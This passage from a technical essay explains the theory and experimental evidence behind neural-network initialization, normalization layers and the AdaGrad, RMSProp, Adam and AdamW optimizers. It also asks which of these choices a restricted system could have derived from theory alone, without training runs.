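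But it also made new predictions. Below the boundary, the difference between two inputs decays over a depth of ξ = −1/ln χ layers, so networks much deeper than ξ should fail to train. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. For χ = 0.9, ξ is 9.5 and the limit is about 57 layers. The proportionality to ξ is a conditional result, while the factor of 6 is an empirical rule that they could not explain.

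The second prediction was that dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, limits the trainable depth whatever the initial weights. Two copies of the same input have different units dropped, so their activations diverge as they pass through the layers. In the experiments, dropping one percent of the units was enough to limit the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

Later work on similar networks adds qualifications. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) points out that information about a signal's amplitude can fade quickly even where correlations between inputs survive.

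### Residual branches

Transformers are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, x ← x + f(x), instead of replacing it. If f preserves the mean square of its input, and f(x) is uncorrelated with x, the mean square of x doubles at every block. If a normalization step first brings the input of f to a mean square of 1, each block adds 1, so a mean square that starts at 1 reaches 1 + N after N blocks.

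Multiplying the last weight matrix of each of the N residual branches by 1/√N divides the variance each branch contributes by N. The total variance is then 2 with normalization and (1 + 1/N)ᴺ, which is always below 2.72, without it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used the 1/√N factor in GPT-2 to account for accumulation along the residual path. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with two branches each, so the factor is 1/√96, or about 0.1.

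Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, applied the same kind of reasoning to a harder case, residual networks without normalization. They rescaled a standard initialization to prevent gradients from exploding or vanishing at the start of training. The networks trained as stably as normalized ones, even with 10,000 layers. With suitable regularization (measures against overfitting), they also matched the best results in image classification and machine translation. The depth scaling is a conditional result, and the paper included both the calculation and the experiments that supported it.

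Initial sharpness matters as well as steady signals. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, describe depth-dependent variance as usual in modern transformers. But in a language model of 70 million weights, they found that it gave a higher initial sharpness than a fixed variance did, which the variance calculation does not predict.

### The standard deviation of 0.02

Many transformers initialize their weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 regardless of width, as Zhou and colleagues did in their main experiments. The same value appears in the 2015 paper by Radford, Metz and Chintala on DCGAN, an image generator, and in the 2018 paper on the first GPT, which also had Radford as lead author. The GPT paper says a simple initialization was sufficient because the model uses layer normalization throughout, but neither paper derives the value. Since Radford worked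 on both, it may have been carried over out of habit, but that is a guess.

A standard deviation of 0.02 is a variance of 0.0004, which equals 1/n only when the layer width n is 2,500. At a width of 768, as in the first GPT, n·Var(w) is 0.31, close to the 1/3 that Glorot and Bengio had criticized, and at 8,192 it is 3.3. Either value would ruin training in a deep network without normalization.

The value 0.02 is an empirical rule, and a restricted system would have no reason to arrive at it. Such a system would more likely choose a variance proportional to 1/n, which the Marin recipe uses and which the rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones also require. The exact constant matters much less with normalization, which returns each layer's input to a standard size before errors can compound.

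## Normalizing activations

Initialization sets the size of the signals only at the start, and training then changes the weights. A normalization layer keeps the size steady throughout training by measuring the signal on every pass and dividing by the result. Write xₜₖ for the value of feature k at token t, with T tokens in the batch and C features per token. Batch normalization gives each feature its own mean and variance, taken over the batch:

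yₜₖ = γₖ(xₜₖ − μₖ)/√(σₖ² + ε) + βₖ, with μₖ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜₖ and σₖ² = (1/T) Σₜ (xₜₖ − μₖ)²

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Layer normalization uses the same formula, but takes the mean and variance over the C features of a single token. RMS normalization leaves out the mean and the shift:

yₜₖ = γₖxₜₖ/√((1/C) Σₖ xₜₖ² + ε)

For a token with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and with γ set to 1 and β to 0, layer normalization subtracts the mean, 5, divides by the standard deviation, 2.24, and returns −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. RMS normalization divides by the root mean square, 5.48, and returns 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. Batch normalization can't process this token alone, because its output depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that batch normalization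 is used mainly in convolutional networks, while transformers use layer or RMS normalization, and language models increasingly use RMS normalization.

### Scaling the columns of a matrix

Numerical analysts have long rescaled matrices before solving equations with them. Van der Sluis (1969) proved in *Condition numbers and equilibration of matrices* that scaling all n columns of a matrix to the same length brings its condition number within a factor √n of the lowest value that any column scaling can reach. For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, such as the Hessian of a bowl-shaped quadratic, scaling each row and its matching column by the same factor so that all diagonal entries are equal brings the condition number within a factor n of the lowest value that this kind of scaling can reach.

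The theorem applies directly to a linear model with squared error. If A is the data matrix, with one row per example and one column per input feature, the Hessian is proportional to AᵀA, and its diagonal entries are proportional to the mean squares of the features. Scaling every feature to a mean square of 1 therefore amounts to nearly optimal diagonal preconditioning.

Centering can help far more than scaling. Suppose there are two independent features, each with mean 10 and variance 1. The Hessian is

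[101 100]
[100 101]

with eigenvalues 201 and 1. The diagonal entries are already equal, so by the theorem no rescaling can bring the condition number below about 100. Subtracting the means reduces it to 1. Both operations are general results, and *Efficient Backprop*, the 1998 paper behind the 1/n rule for initial weights, recommends them for a network's inputs.

The theory is harder to apply inside a network, because Van der Sluis's theorem applies to a fixed matrix that is scaled once, and the inputs to a hidden layer change at every step. Layer and RMS normalization also scale the rows, since they divide all the features of a token by the same number. The corresponding theorem for m rows only guarantees a factor of √m, and √m is about 2,000 for a batch of 4.2 million tokens. Scaling the rows also changes the function the network computes, because it discards the overall size of each token's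 signal. Preconditioning theory therefore gives some support to batch normalization, but almost none to the layer and RMS normalization used in language models.

### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, extended the advice about normalizing inputs to layers deep in the network, whose inputs are the outputs of the layer below. They thought this would help because training is slowed when the weights of the lower layers change, which changes the distribution of inputs to the upper layers and forces them to readjust. They called this change in distribution internal covariate shift.

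Ioffe and Szegedy explained why normalization has to be part of the network. Suppose a layer adds a learned bias b and then subtracts the mean of the result. If gradient descent ignores the subtraction, it updates b to reduce the loss, but the subtraction cancels the update and the loss stays the same. This repeats at every step, so b grows without limit. Their early models blew up when they computed the normalization outside the gradient step. They fixed this by differentiating through the mean and variance, which takes only the chain rule.

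They tested the method on Inception, an image network.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes too, learning rate × 5 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes too, learning rate × 30 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The other changes included removing dropout and weakening the penalty on large weights, so normalization alone doesn't account for the fourteenfold reduction in training steps. But normalization did make the higher learning rates possible, since the original network diverged when its learning rate was raised fivefold.

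The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit, which varied less with batch normalization. The normalized network also performed better, but the experiment does not show that one effect caused the other. Others nevertheless built on the idea. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, presents internal covariate shift as an established problem and offers another method for removing it.

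In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation by causing the shift on purpose. They trained three versions of a VGG network on CIFAR-10: one without normalization, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than 1, and its distribution changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in the unnormalized network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized one. When they added the same noise to the unnormalized network, it didn't train at all.

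This rules out the claim that layers need inputs with a stable mean and variance. Normalization may still keep disturbances from building up over many layers, because each normalization layer removes part of the noise from the layer before.

In a second test, Santurkar and colleagues defined the shift more broadly, as the difference between a layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had a larger shift than those without. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients before and after the update were almost identical without normalization and almost uncorrelated with normalization, yet the normalized network trained better.

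Santurkar et al. (2018) attribute the benefit of batch normalization to a smoother loss. They moved along the gradient from points on the training path and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times as much in the unnormalized network. They also proved that inserting batch normalization after a layer multiplies the size of the gradient with respect to that layer's outputs by at most γ/σ, and usually by less, where γ is batch normalization's scale parameter and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. In practice σ tends to be large, which makes the gradient smaller. But the bound compares two networks with the same weights at one moment, so it doesn't establish that the loss stays smoother along the different paths the two networks take in training.

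Santurkar and colleagues also tried dividing activations by other measures of their size, such as the mean absolute value. These methods worked about as well as batch normalization, although the distributions shifted more than they did without normalization. Using the standard deviation in particular therefore seems to matter little.

Later accounts have not settled on one mechanism. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) attributes the benefits mainly to larger learning rates. In the unnormalized networks it studied, large updates made the activations grow with depth until the loss diverged. This is compatible with a smoother loss, which would also permit larger steps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) on each. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) shows that batch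 normalization moves the boundaries of these regions towards the data, even when the weights are random, and calls this a "smart initialization". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers the smoother loss only as an intuition. The original paper won a test-of-time award in 2025, and according to the blog post *BatchNorm ten years on*, Ioffe spent part of his talk on the research for and against the various explanations.

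Batch normalization passes the first test for a derivation because Ioffe and Szegedy had a theoretical argument for it before they tried it. It fails the fourth because other researchers' measurements did not support their main premise. The conditioning argument could have suggested the method, but someone still had to train a network to learn that it helped, so batch normalization is an empirical rule. The smoothness account is a post-hoc explanation. For developers assessing a restricted system, this example shows that a wrong theory can lead to a useful technique, so checking whether the system's reasoning is sound won't show whether its proposals will work.

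### Scale invariance and the effective learning rate

One consequence of normalization follows from calculus alone. Suppose a normalization layer comes directly after a weight matrix w. Multiplying w by a positive number c multiplies the matrix's outputs by c, and the normalization divides them by c again, so apart from the tiny effect of ε the loss doesn't change:

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), and therefore

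∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

Weights that are c times as large receive gradients c times smaller. A step of gradient descent from cw leads to

cw − (η/c)∇L(w) = c[w − (η/c²)∇L(w)].

When batch normalization follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights w by a positive constant c leaves the loss unchanged and divides the gradient by c. Only the direction of the weights affects the loss, and a gradient step from cw with learning rate η changes that direction exactly as a step from w with learning rate η/c² would. Ioffe and Szegedy stated the invariance and the 1/c rule for gradients in their 2015 paper.

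For example, the loss L(w) = 1 − w₁/‖w‖ depends only on the direction of the two-dimensional vector w. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. At w = (0, 1) the gradient is (−1, 0), so the step leads to (0.1, 1) and turns the vector by 5.7 degrees. At w = (0, 10) the loss is the same, but the gradient is (−0.1, 0), so the step leads to (0.01, 10) and turns the vector by 0.057 degrees. Making the weights ten times as large therefore makes the effective learning rate a hundred times smaller.

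The gradient in this example is perpendicular to the weights. That holds for every scale-invariant loss, because moving along w changes nothing. By Pythagoras, each step of plain gradient descent therefore makes the weights longer:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

This protects the run against a learning rate that is too high. With η = 1, the first step in the example leads from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The squared length doubles, which halves the effective learning rate for the next step. A network with normalization can therefore recover from early steps that would make another network diverge, which may explain part of its tolerance for high learning rates. Learning would eventually halt if the growth continued forever, but weight decay counteracts it (see the section on scaling settings up).

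Two qualifications matter for language models. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so the effective learning rate falls by a factor of c rather than c². In most transformers, a branch's output is added to the residual stream before any normalization. Scaling the branch's last matrix therefore changes the branch's share of the sum, so that matrix isn't scale-invariant on its own.

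Scale invariance depends on a normalization layer following the weight matrix, which is easy to check from the definition of the network. A restricted system that had normalization could derive all of this in a few minutes, and would then know that the size of the initial weights and the learning rate can't be tuned separately for such matrices.

### Where to put the layer

The original 2017 transformer normalizes after adding each block's output to its input, x ← Norm(x + f(x)), an arrangement called post-norm. GPT-2 moved the normalization to the input of each block, x ← x + f(Norm(x)), which is called pre-norm, and added another normalization layer after the last block.

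The derivative of RMS normalization explains the main difference at the start of training. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) gives it, for γ = 1, as

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/RMS(x))(δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/C),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. On the way back, the layer therefore divides gradients by the root mean square of its input. Suppose, as in the previous section, that each branch adds 1 to the mean square of x. In post-norm, the last normalization layer receives a signal of size √2. In pre-norm, the signal has grown over all N blocks to √(1 + N), which is 9.8 for the 96 branches of the largest GPT-2. The gradients that reach the last block are then about seven times larger in post-norm than in pre-norm, and the gap widens with depth.

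*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong et al., 2020) analyzed how the placement of layer normalization affects gradients at the start of training, and tested the analysis on translation models and BERT. Post-norm transformers initially had large gradients near the output and needed warmup, while pre-norm transformers trained well without it. GPT-2 already used pre-norm, so the derivation came after the practice, but the prediction about warmup was new. The effect of placement on the first gradients is therefore a conditional result.

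Which placement of normalization gives the best finished model is still known only from experiment. A drawback of pre-norm is that late blocks change the signal little. By the same arithmetic, the output of the 96th branch is only about a tenth the size of the stream it is added to. Olmo 3 instead normalizes the output of each component before adding it to the stream.

Olmo 3 also normalizes the queries and keys. Attention computes a score q·k/√d from a query q and a key k, each with d entries, and softmax turns the scores into weights proportional to their exponentials. If the vectors grow during training, so do the scores. Once one score exceeds the rest by 20, each of the others gets about two billionths of its weight, and almost no gradient flows back through the softmax. After RMS normalization with γ = 1, both vectors have length √d, so no score can exceed √d in size, which is 11.3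 for d = 128.

The limit that query-key normalization places on attention scores follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Whether scores would otherwise grow enough to cause trouble can be found only by training models, which can take a lot of compute. Zhai and colleagues observed a related failure, in which attention concentrates on very few tokens. In 2023 they proposed preventing it by controlling the largest singular value of the weight matrices.

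### Transformers without normalization

Zhu and colleagues plotted the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs in trained transformers. For a single token, the points lie on a straight line. Tokens with a larger spread get a flatter line, however, and in the deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve like that of tanh. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh,

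y = γ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is one learned number per layer. The function acts on each value separately and computes no means or variances. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, then searched through many functions with similar shapes. The best was Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where erf is a rescaled cumulative normal distribution and s is a learned shift.

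| Model and measure | Normalized | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, accuracy on ImageNet | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet | 76.2% | 68.9% | not tested |

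ViT-B and ViT-L are image transformers, LLaMA is Meta's family of language models, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that normally uses batch normalization. The results show that transformers can do without normalization only if something else restrains large values. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept only the factor α, ViT-B reached 61.0 percent and then diverged. Choosing the initial weights carefully wasn't enough either. Fixup, an initialization method that had trained very deep residual networks without normalization, reached only 77.2 percent on ViT-B, even after a search for the best learning rate.

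For language models, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The LLaMA runs used 200 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of what Olmo 3 trained on. Zhu and colleagues also had to add a learned scale factor after the first layer and tune the starting value of α, which fell from 1.0 at a width of 1,024 to 0.2 in attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere at a width of 8,192. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh doesn't explicitly control how the signal's mean and variance grow with depth, so it doesn't guarantee stability in larger models. According to *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026), Derf also loses information about large values. Once αx exceeds 3, it gives inputs of 10 and 100 practically the same output, whereas RMS normalization preserves their ratio.

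Chen and colleagues found that the normalized version had the lowest training loss in all ten models they compared. They attribute Derf's higher accuracy to better generalization. If they are right, normalization still helps optimization more than its replacements do, and the replacements work partly by reducing overfitting.

A derivation of Dynamic Tanh appeared in the same month as the method. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* starts from the derivative of RMS normalization, ignores the influence of the features on each other, and treats the root mean square as a constant, c. This leaves the equation

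dy/dx = (1/c)(1 − y²/C),

which has the solution y = √C tanh(x/(c√C)). But if the root mean square really were constant, RMS normalization would simply be y = x/c, and the term y²/C would not appear. The derivation also singles out tanh, and nine months later Chen and colleagues found that erf worked better. This is a post-hoc explanation, and both replacements are empirical rules. A restricted system might well think of squashing large values with a bounded function, but it would need training runs to learn that this can replace normalization in a transformer and costs ResNet-50 seven points of accuracy.

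## Choosing an update rule: AdaGrad, Adam and AdamW

An update rule uses the gradients seen so far to compute a change to the weights. The Marin recipe uses AdamW, which differs from gradient descent with momentum mainly in that it gives each weight its own scale factor. The scale factors come from AdaGrad, a method derived for convex problems. The later changes that turned AdaGrad into AdamW rest much more on experiment.

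### AdaGrad and its bound

Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, worked on online learning. In each round t, the learner chooses weights wₜ, receives a convex loss fₜ and pays fₜ(wₜ). Its regret is the total it pays minus what the best fixed weights w* would have paid. Suppose the learner divides the gradient of each weight i by a scale sᵢ, so that the step is −(η/sᵢ)gᵢ. For fixed scales, a standard argument bounds the regret by

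Σᵢ [ sᵢD²/(2η) + (η/(2sᵢ)) Σₜ gₜᵢ² ],

where D is the largest distance between any weight and its best value. The first term grows when the steps are too short and the second when they are too long. Let Gᵢ be the square root of Σₜ gₜᵢ². Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives sᵢ = ηGᵢ/D, so the best step is −(D/Gᵢ)gᵢ and the bound becomes D ΣGᵢ.

The learner can't use these scales, because they depend on gradients it hasn't seen yet. AdaGrad replaces the full sum with the sum so far:

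wᵢ ← wᵢ − η gₜᵢ/√(g₁ᵢ² + … + gₜᵢ²)

Duchi and colleagues proved that the regret is then at most √2·D ΣGᵢ, provided no weight is ever further than D from its best value. Not knowing the future increases the bound by only a factor of √2. The proof uses convexity and calculus but no facts about networks, so the result is general.

AdaGrad helps most when some features are rare but informative, as words are in text classification. The conference version of the paper gives an example in which d features appear one at a time and a single appearance is enough to learn each one. AdaGrad takes a full-sized step the first time each feature appears, so its total loss is about d. Gradient descent with the usual learning rate of 1/√t takes smaller and smaller steps, so its total loss grows like d√d. With 10,000 features, the total loss is about 10,000 for AdaGrad and on the order of a million for gradient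 descent.

A language model has features of this kind in its input layer, which stores a vector for every token in the vocabulary. A rare token's vector gets a gradient only when that token appears in the input. We can apply the AdaGrad argument to this layer without training a model, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold, because it assumes convexity and Tran and colleagues found that the loss of GPT-2 isn't convex.

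### RMSProp and Adam

AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients never shrinks, so if the gradients stay the same size, the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t. The *RMSProp* section of Dive into Deep Learning describes this as generally appropriate for convex problems but perhaps not for neural networks. RMSProp replaces the sum with a running average, so the influence of old gradients decreases over time.

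The method appeared in lecture slides, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, which present it as a repair of an older rule that used only the sign of each gradient. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients cancel, so the weight should stay roughly where it is. The sign rule moves it nine steps one way and one step back. RMSProp keeps

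v ← 0.9v + 0.1g²

for each weight and divides the gradient by √v. If the ten batches repeat, the nine small gradients move the weight by 3.1 learning rates in total and the large one moves it back by 2.5. The net drift is about 0.7 learning rates, compared with 8 for the sign rule. The slides derive no bound, and their evidence is an unpublished finding by Tijmen Tieleman that dividing by √v makes learning work much better.

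Kingma and Ba added momentum in 2014 and called the result Adam. For each weight with gradient g at step t, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The third line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so after t steps the coefficients in each add up to 1 − βᵗ instead of 1. Dividing by 1 − βᵗ makes them add up to 1.

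With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and η = 0.001, a first gradient of 4 gives m = 0.4 and v = 0.8. Bias correction changes these to 4 and 16, so the weight moves by 0.001 × 4/√16 = 0.001. A first gradient of 0.002 would have moved it just as far. If the second gradient is −2, m becomes 0.16 and v becomes 0.96, and bias correction changes them to 0.84 and 9.85. The weight then moves by only 0.00027 because the two gradients have opposite signs.

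Without Adam's bias correction, the first step would be 0.45 times as long with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and 3.2 times as long with β₂ = 0.999. Someone who knows about running averages would find the correction quickly, but it may not matter much. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports that leaving it out did not affect results at the best settings.

### The failed convergence proof

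Kingma and Ba published Adam with a proof that its regret on convex problems grows no faster than √T over T rounds. In 2018 Reddi and colleagues showed that the proof was wrong and gave a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the optimum.

An example with 100 batches shows how Adam can move a weight to the worst point. A single weight w must stay between −1 and 1. One batch has the loss 100w and each of the other 99 has the loss −w, so the average loss is w/100 and the best choice is w = −1. Adam goes through the batches in a fixed order, with β₁ = 0. If β₂ = 0.95, the large gradient raises v in the same step in which it arrives, which limits that step to about 4.5 learning rates toward −1. v then decays, and the other 99 batches move w a total of about 19 learning rates toward 1, so w ends up at 1, the worst point. If β₂ = 0.9999, v hardly changes between batches. The large gradient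 then moves w 9.93 learning rates toward −1 and the other batches move it back 9.85, so w drifts slowly toward −1.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which keeps the largest v so far in the denominator, so that the effect of a large gradient on v doesn't decay. People kept using Adam, and Yushun Zhang's convergence theorem, described earlier, later justified this for β₂ close enough to 1. The theorem also implies that Adam reaches a point of exactly zero gradient if the gradients of all batches vanish whenever the full gradient does. Zhang also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is too small.

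The convergence rate in Zhang's theorem is comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Adam. Proofs that assume only smoothness can hardly do better. If the curvature never exceeds S, the loss after a step d is at most

L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + (S/2)‖d‖²,

and the step that minimizes this expression is −∇L(w)/S, which is gradient descent. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, point out that standard analyses of Adam only show that it isn't much worse than gradient descent. A restricted system that chose its optimizer by the available theorems might therefore have picked AMSGrad or plain gradient descent.

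### AdamW's weight decay

Statisticians often discourage large weights by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The penalty adds λw to the gradient. In gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. In Adam it doesn't, because Adam divides λw by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient.

Take two weights that both equal 1, with λ = 0.1, and suppose their gradients have random signs and typical sizes of 10 and 0.01. Adam shrinks the first by about 0.01η per step and the second by about η, a hundredfold difference that nobody intended. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW takes the decay out of the division:

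w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

Both weights now shrink by 0.1η. This is called decoupled weight decay. Algebra shows that it differs from the penalty, but only experiments can show which gives the better network. According to Orvieto and Gower, Adam quickly became the standard optimizer in deep learning after this change.

### Turning the valley

The discussion of preconditioning showed that separate scale factors suit the valley ½(100x² + y²) but not the same valley rotated by 45 degrees. In the unrotated valley, the gradient at (1, 1) is (100, 1). Adam's first step divides each component by its own size, which gives (1, 1), so with η = 1 the step lands on the minimum.

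After the turn, the same starting point has the coordinates (1.41, 0), and the gradient there is (71.4, 70.0). Dividing each component by its own size again gives (1, 1), but this is now the steep direction, so the step leaves the error along the valley floor unchanged at any learning rate.

The starting point (1, 1) was favorable because the size of a gradient depends on the distance from the minimum as well as the curvature. Dividing by that size corrects for curvature only when the distances vary less across coordinates than the curvatures do. Hinton and colleagues warned in their slides that separate learning rates deal only with effects along the axes. The full version of AdaGrad, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse square root of a matrix, can also handle a rotated valley, but for a large network that matrix, like the Hessian, is too large to store.

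Zhang tested this on quadratics with random Hessians. Adam did worse than gradient descent when the Hessian was dense, and improved as the Hessian came closer to diagonal. Zhang then computed the Hessians of small networks and found that training made them nearly block-diagonal, with one block for each row of a weight matrix. This is partly because each output of y = Wx depends on only one row of W. In transformers, the blocks also differ strongly from one another.

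This structure suggests that Adam needs different scales for different blocks, but not for every weight within a block. Zhang and his coauthors used this idea to design Adam-mini, which has fewer learning rates, stores its averages in half the memory Adam uses and performs about as well. The theory correctly predicted that this design would work, which makes it more credible than an explanation that only accounts for Adam's known success.

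### Noise and rare words

Before 2023, a common explanation for Adam's success on language was that it limits the damage from gradient noise, which in language models includes occasional very large errors. If this were the main cause, Adam's advantage should shrink as the batch grows and vanish when every step uses all the data.

Kunstner and colleagues tested this on two image tasks and three language tasks, with models ranging from a small convolutional network to Transformer-XL. They increased the batch size about fourfold at a time, up to the full dataset, and tuned a constant learning rate for each size. On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and gradient descent did not shrink even with full batches, and on some it grew. Gradient descent followed nearly the same curve at most batch sizes, while Adam needed fewer steps as batches grew.

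They also tried sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. With small batches it was sometimes worse than gradient descent. With full batches and momentum, it closed most of the gap to Adam, and on some tasks it beat Adam. Dividing the gradient by its overall length helped less. So the benefit came mostly from changing the direction of the step, which gradient clipping doesn't do. Full-batch training takes a lot of computation, however, and these runs had few steps, so they may show only the beginning of training.

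Rare words may be one reason the direction matters. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and split the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each with about a tenth of the data. Adam made progress on all ten groups, but gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest ones.

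A weighted quadratic shows how this can happen. Let token k contribute ½πₖwₖ² to the loss, where πₖ is its frequency. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error wₖ by 1 − ηπₖ. If the most frequent token makes up 5 percent of the text, η can't be much larger than 1/0.05 = 20. At η = 20, halving the error for a token that makes up 0.001 percent of the text takes about 3,500 steps. Sign descent moves every wₖ by η, however rare the token. Each rare token contributes little to the loss, but there are so many that together they make up much of the text.

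The 2024 paper also produced the effect on purpose. Kunstner and colleagues took MNIST, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, which they made by copying digits and putting a barcode in a corner. Gradient descent and Adam could both fit the original data. On the altered data, gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the examples that belonged to rare classes, while Adam progressed on both halves. A linear model showed the same pattern. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that class imbalance is the only cause, and they found that it isn't always enough to produce the effect, because gradient descent fits rare classes quickly when all the examples are nearly orthogonal.

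### How much better than taking signs

Orvieto and Gower measured how much of Adam's advantage simpler rules can reproduce. They trained more than 1,300 language models and tuned each rule separately. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on new text for models with 160 million weights.

| Update rule | What the learning rate multiplies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | average gradient, divided by √v | 21.9 |
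| Signum | sign of the average gradient | 23.2 |
| RMSProp | current gradient, divided by √v | 27.0 |
| Momentum, each component clipped | average gradient, with large components cut | 33.4 |
| Sign descent | sign of the current gradient | 36.8 |
| Momentum, gradient clipped | average of gradients cut to length 1 | 37.8 |
| Momentum | average gradient | 53.6 |

Signum closes 96 percent of the gap between momentum and Adam, but Adam reached Signum's final result with three quarters of the training, which is a large saving in an expensive run. The last two rows also show that Adam's advantage looks much larger against unclipped gradient descent than against the clipped version that a competent user would run.

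They also found that setting β₁ = β₂ was nearly optimal, never costing more than 0.3 points of perplexity across the batch sizes they tried. With equal constants, v − m² is the variance of recent gradients, and the step can be written as

η·sign(m)/√(1 + variance/m²).

With equal decay constants, Adam takes a full sign step when recent gradients agree and a shorter one when they are mostly noise. This fits the full-batch experiments, in which sign descent came close to Adam once sampling noise was gone. The explanation is still post hoc, because it assumes equal constants and that choice came from experiments.

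### No single cause

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared the rival explanations under one procedure. They clipped gradients for both optimizers, tuned the learning rate and momentum together, and used no weight decay. On web text, a transformer with 50 million weights ended with a loss about 8 percent higher under gradient descent with momentum than under Adam. When they replaced attention with convolutions, the gap was about 10 percent, so attention isn't necessary for the gap.

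Rare words aren't necessary for Adam's advantage either. Adam still led by about 11 percent on the human genome, which has a vocabulary of five symbols in nearly uniform proportions. Rare classes also don't reliably produce a gap. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on imbalanced photographs with a more modern image transformer and clipping, the gap shrank by 93 percent.

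For language models, however, their results point to the layers that deal with single tokens. Using Adam only for the output layer, and gradient descent with momentum for the rest, removed 69 percent of the gap, while using Adam only for the input vectors removed 33 percent.

The network's design also matters. One experiment changed ResNet-50, an older image network, step by step towards the newer ConvNeXt and trained each version for one pass through ImageNet-21K, a large collection of photographs.

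| Network | Training loss, Adam | Training loss, gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.13 | 5.34 |
| with layer instead of batch normalization | 7.73 | 7.16 |
| and GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU | 6.28 | 6.31 |
| and a separate convolution for each channel | 6.07 | 6.79 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.96 | 6.88 |

The oldest network trained without Adam has the lowest loss in the table. This fits Rahimi and Recht's suspicion that people choose network designs to suit the optimizer they already use.

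In most settings, gradient descent did better with small batches and Adam did better with large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook gradient descent varied with the data and the network. Adam did better on the genome data even with a batch size of 1, and gradient descent still did better for ResNet-50 with a batch size of 65,536.

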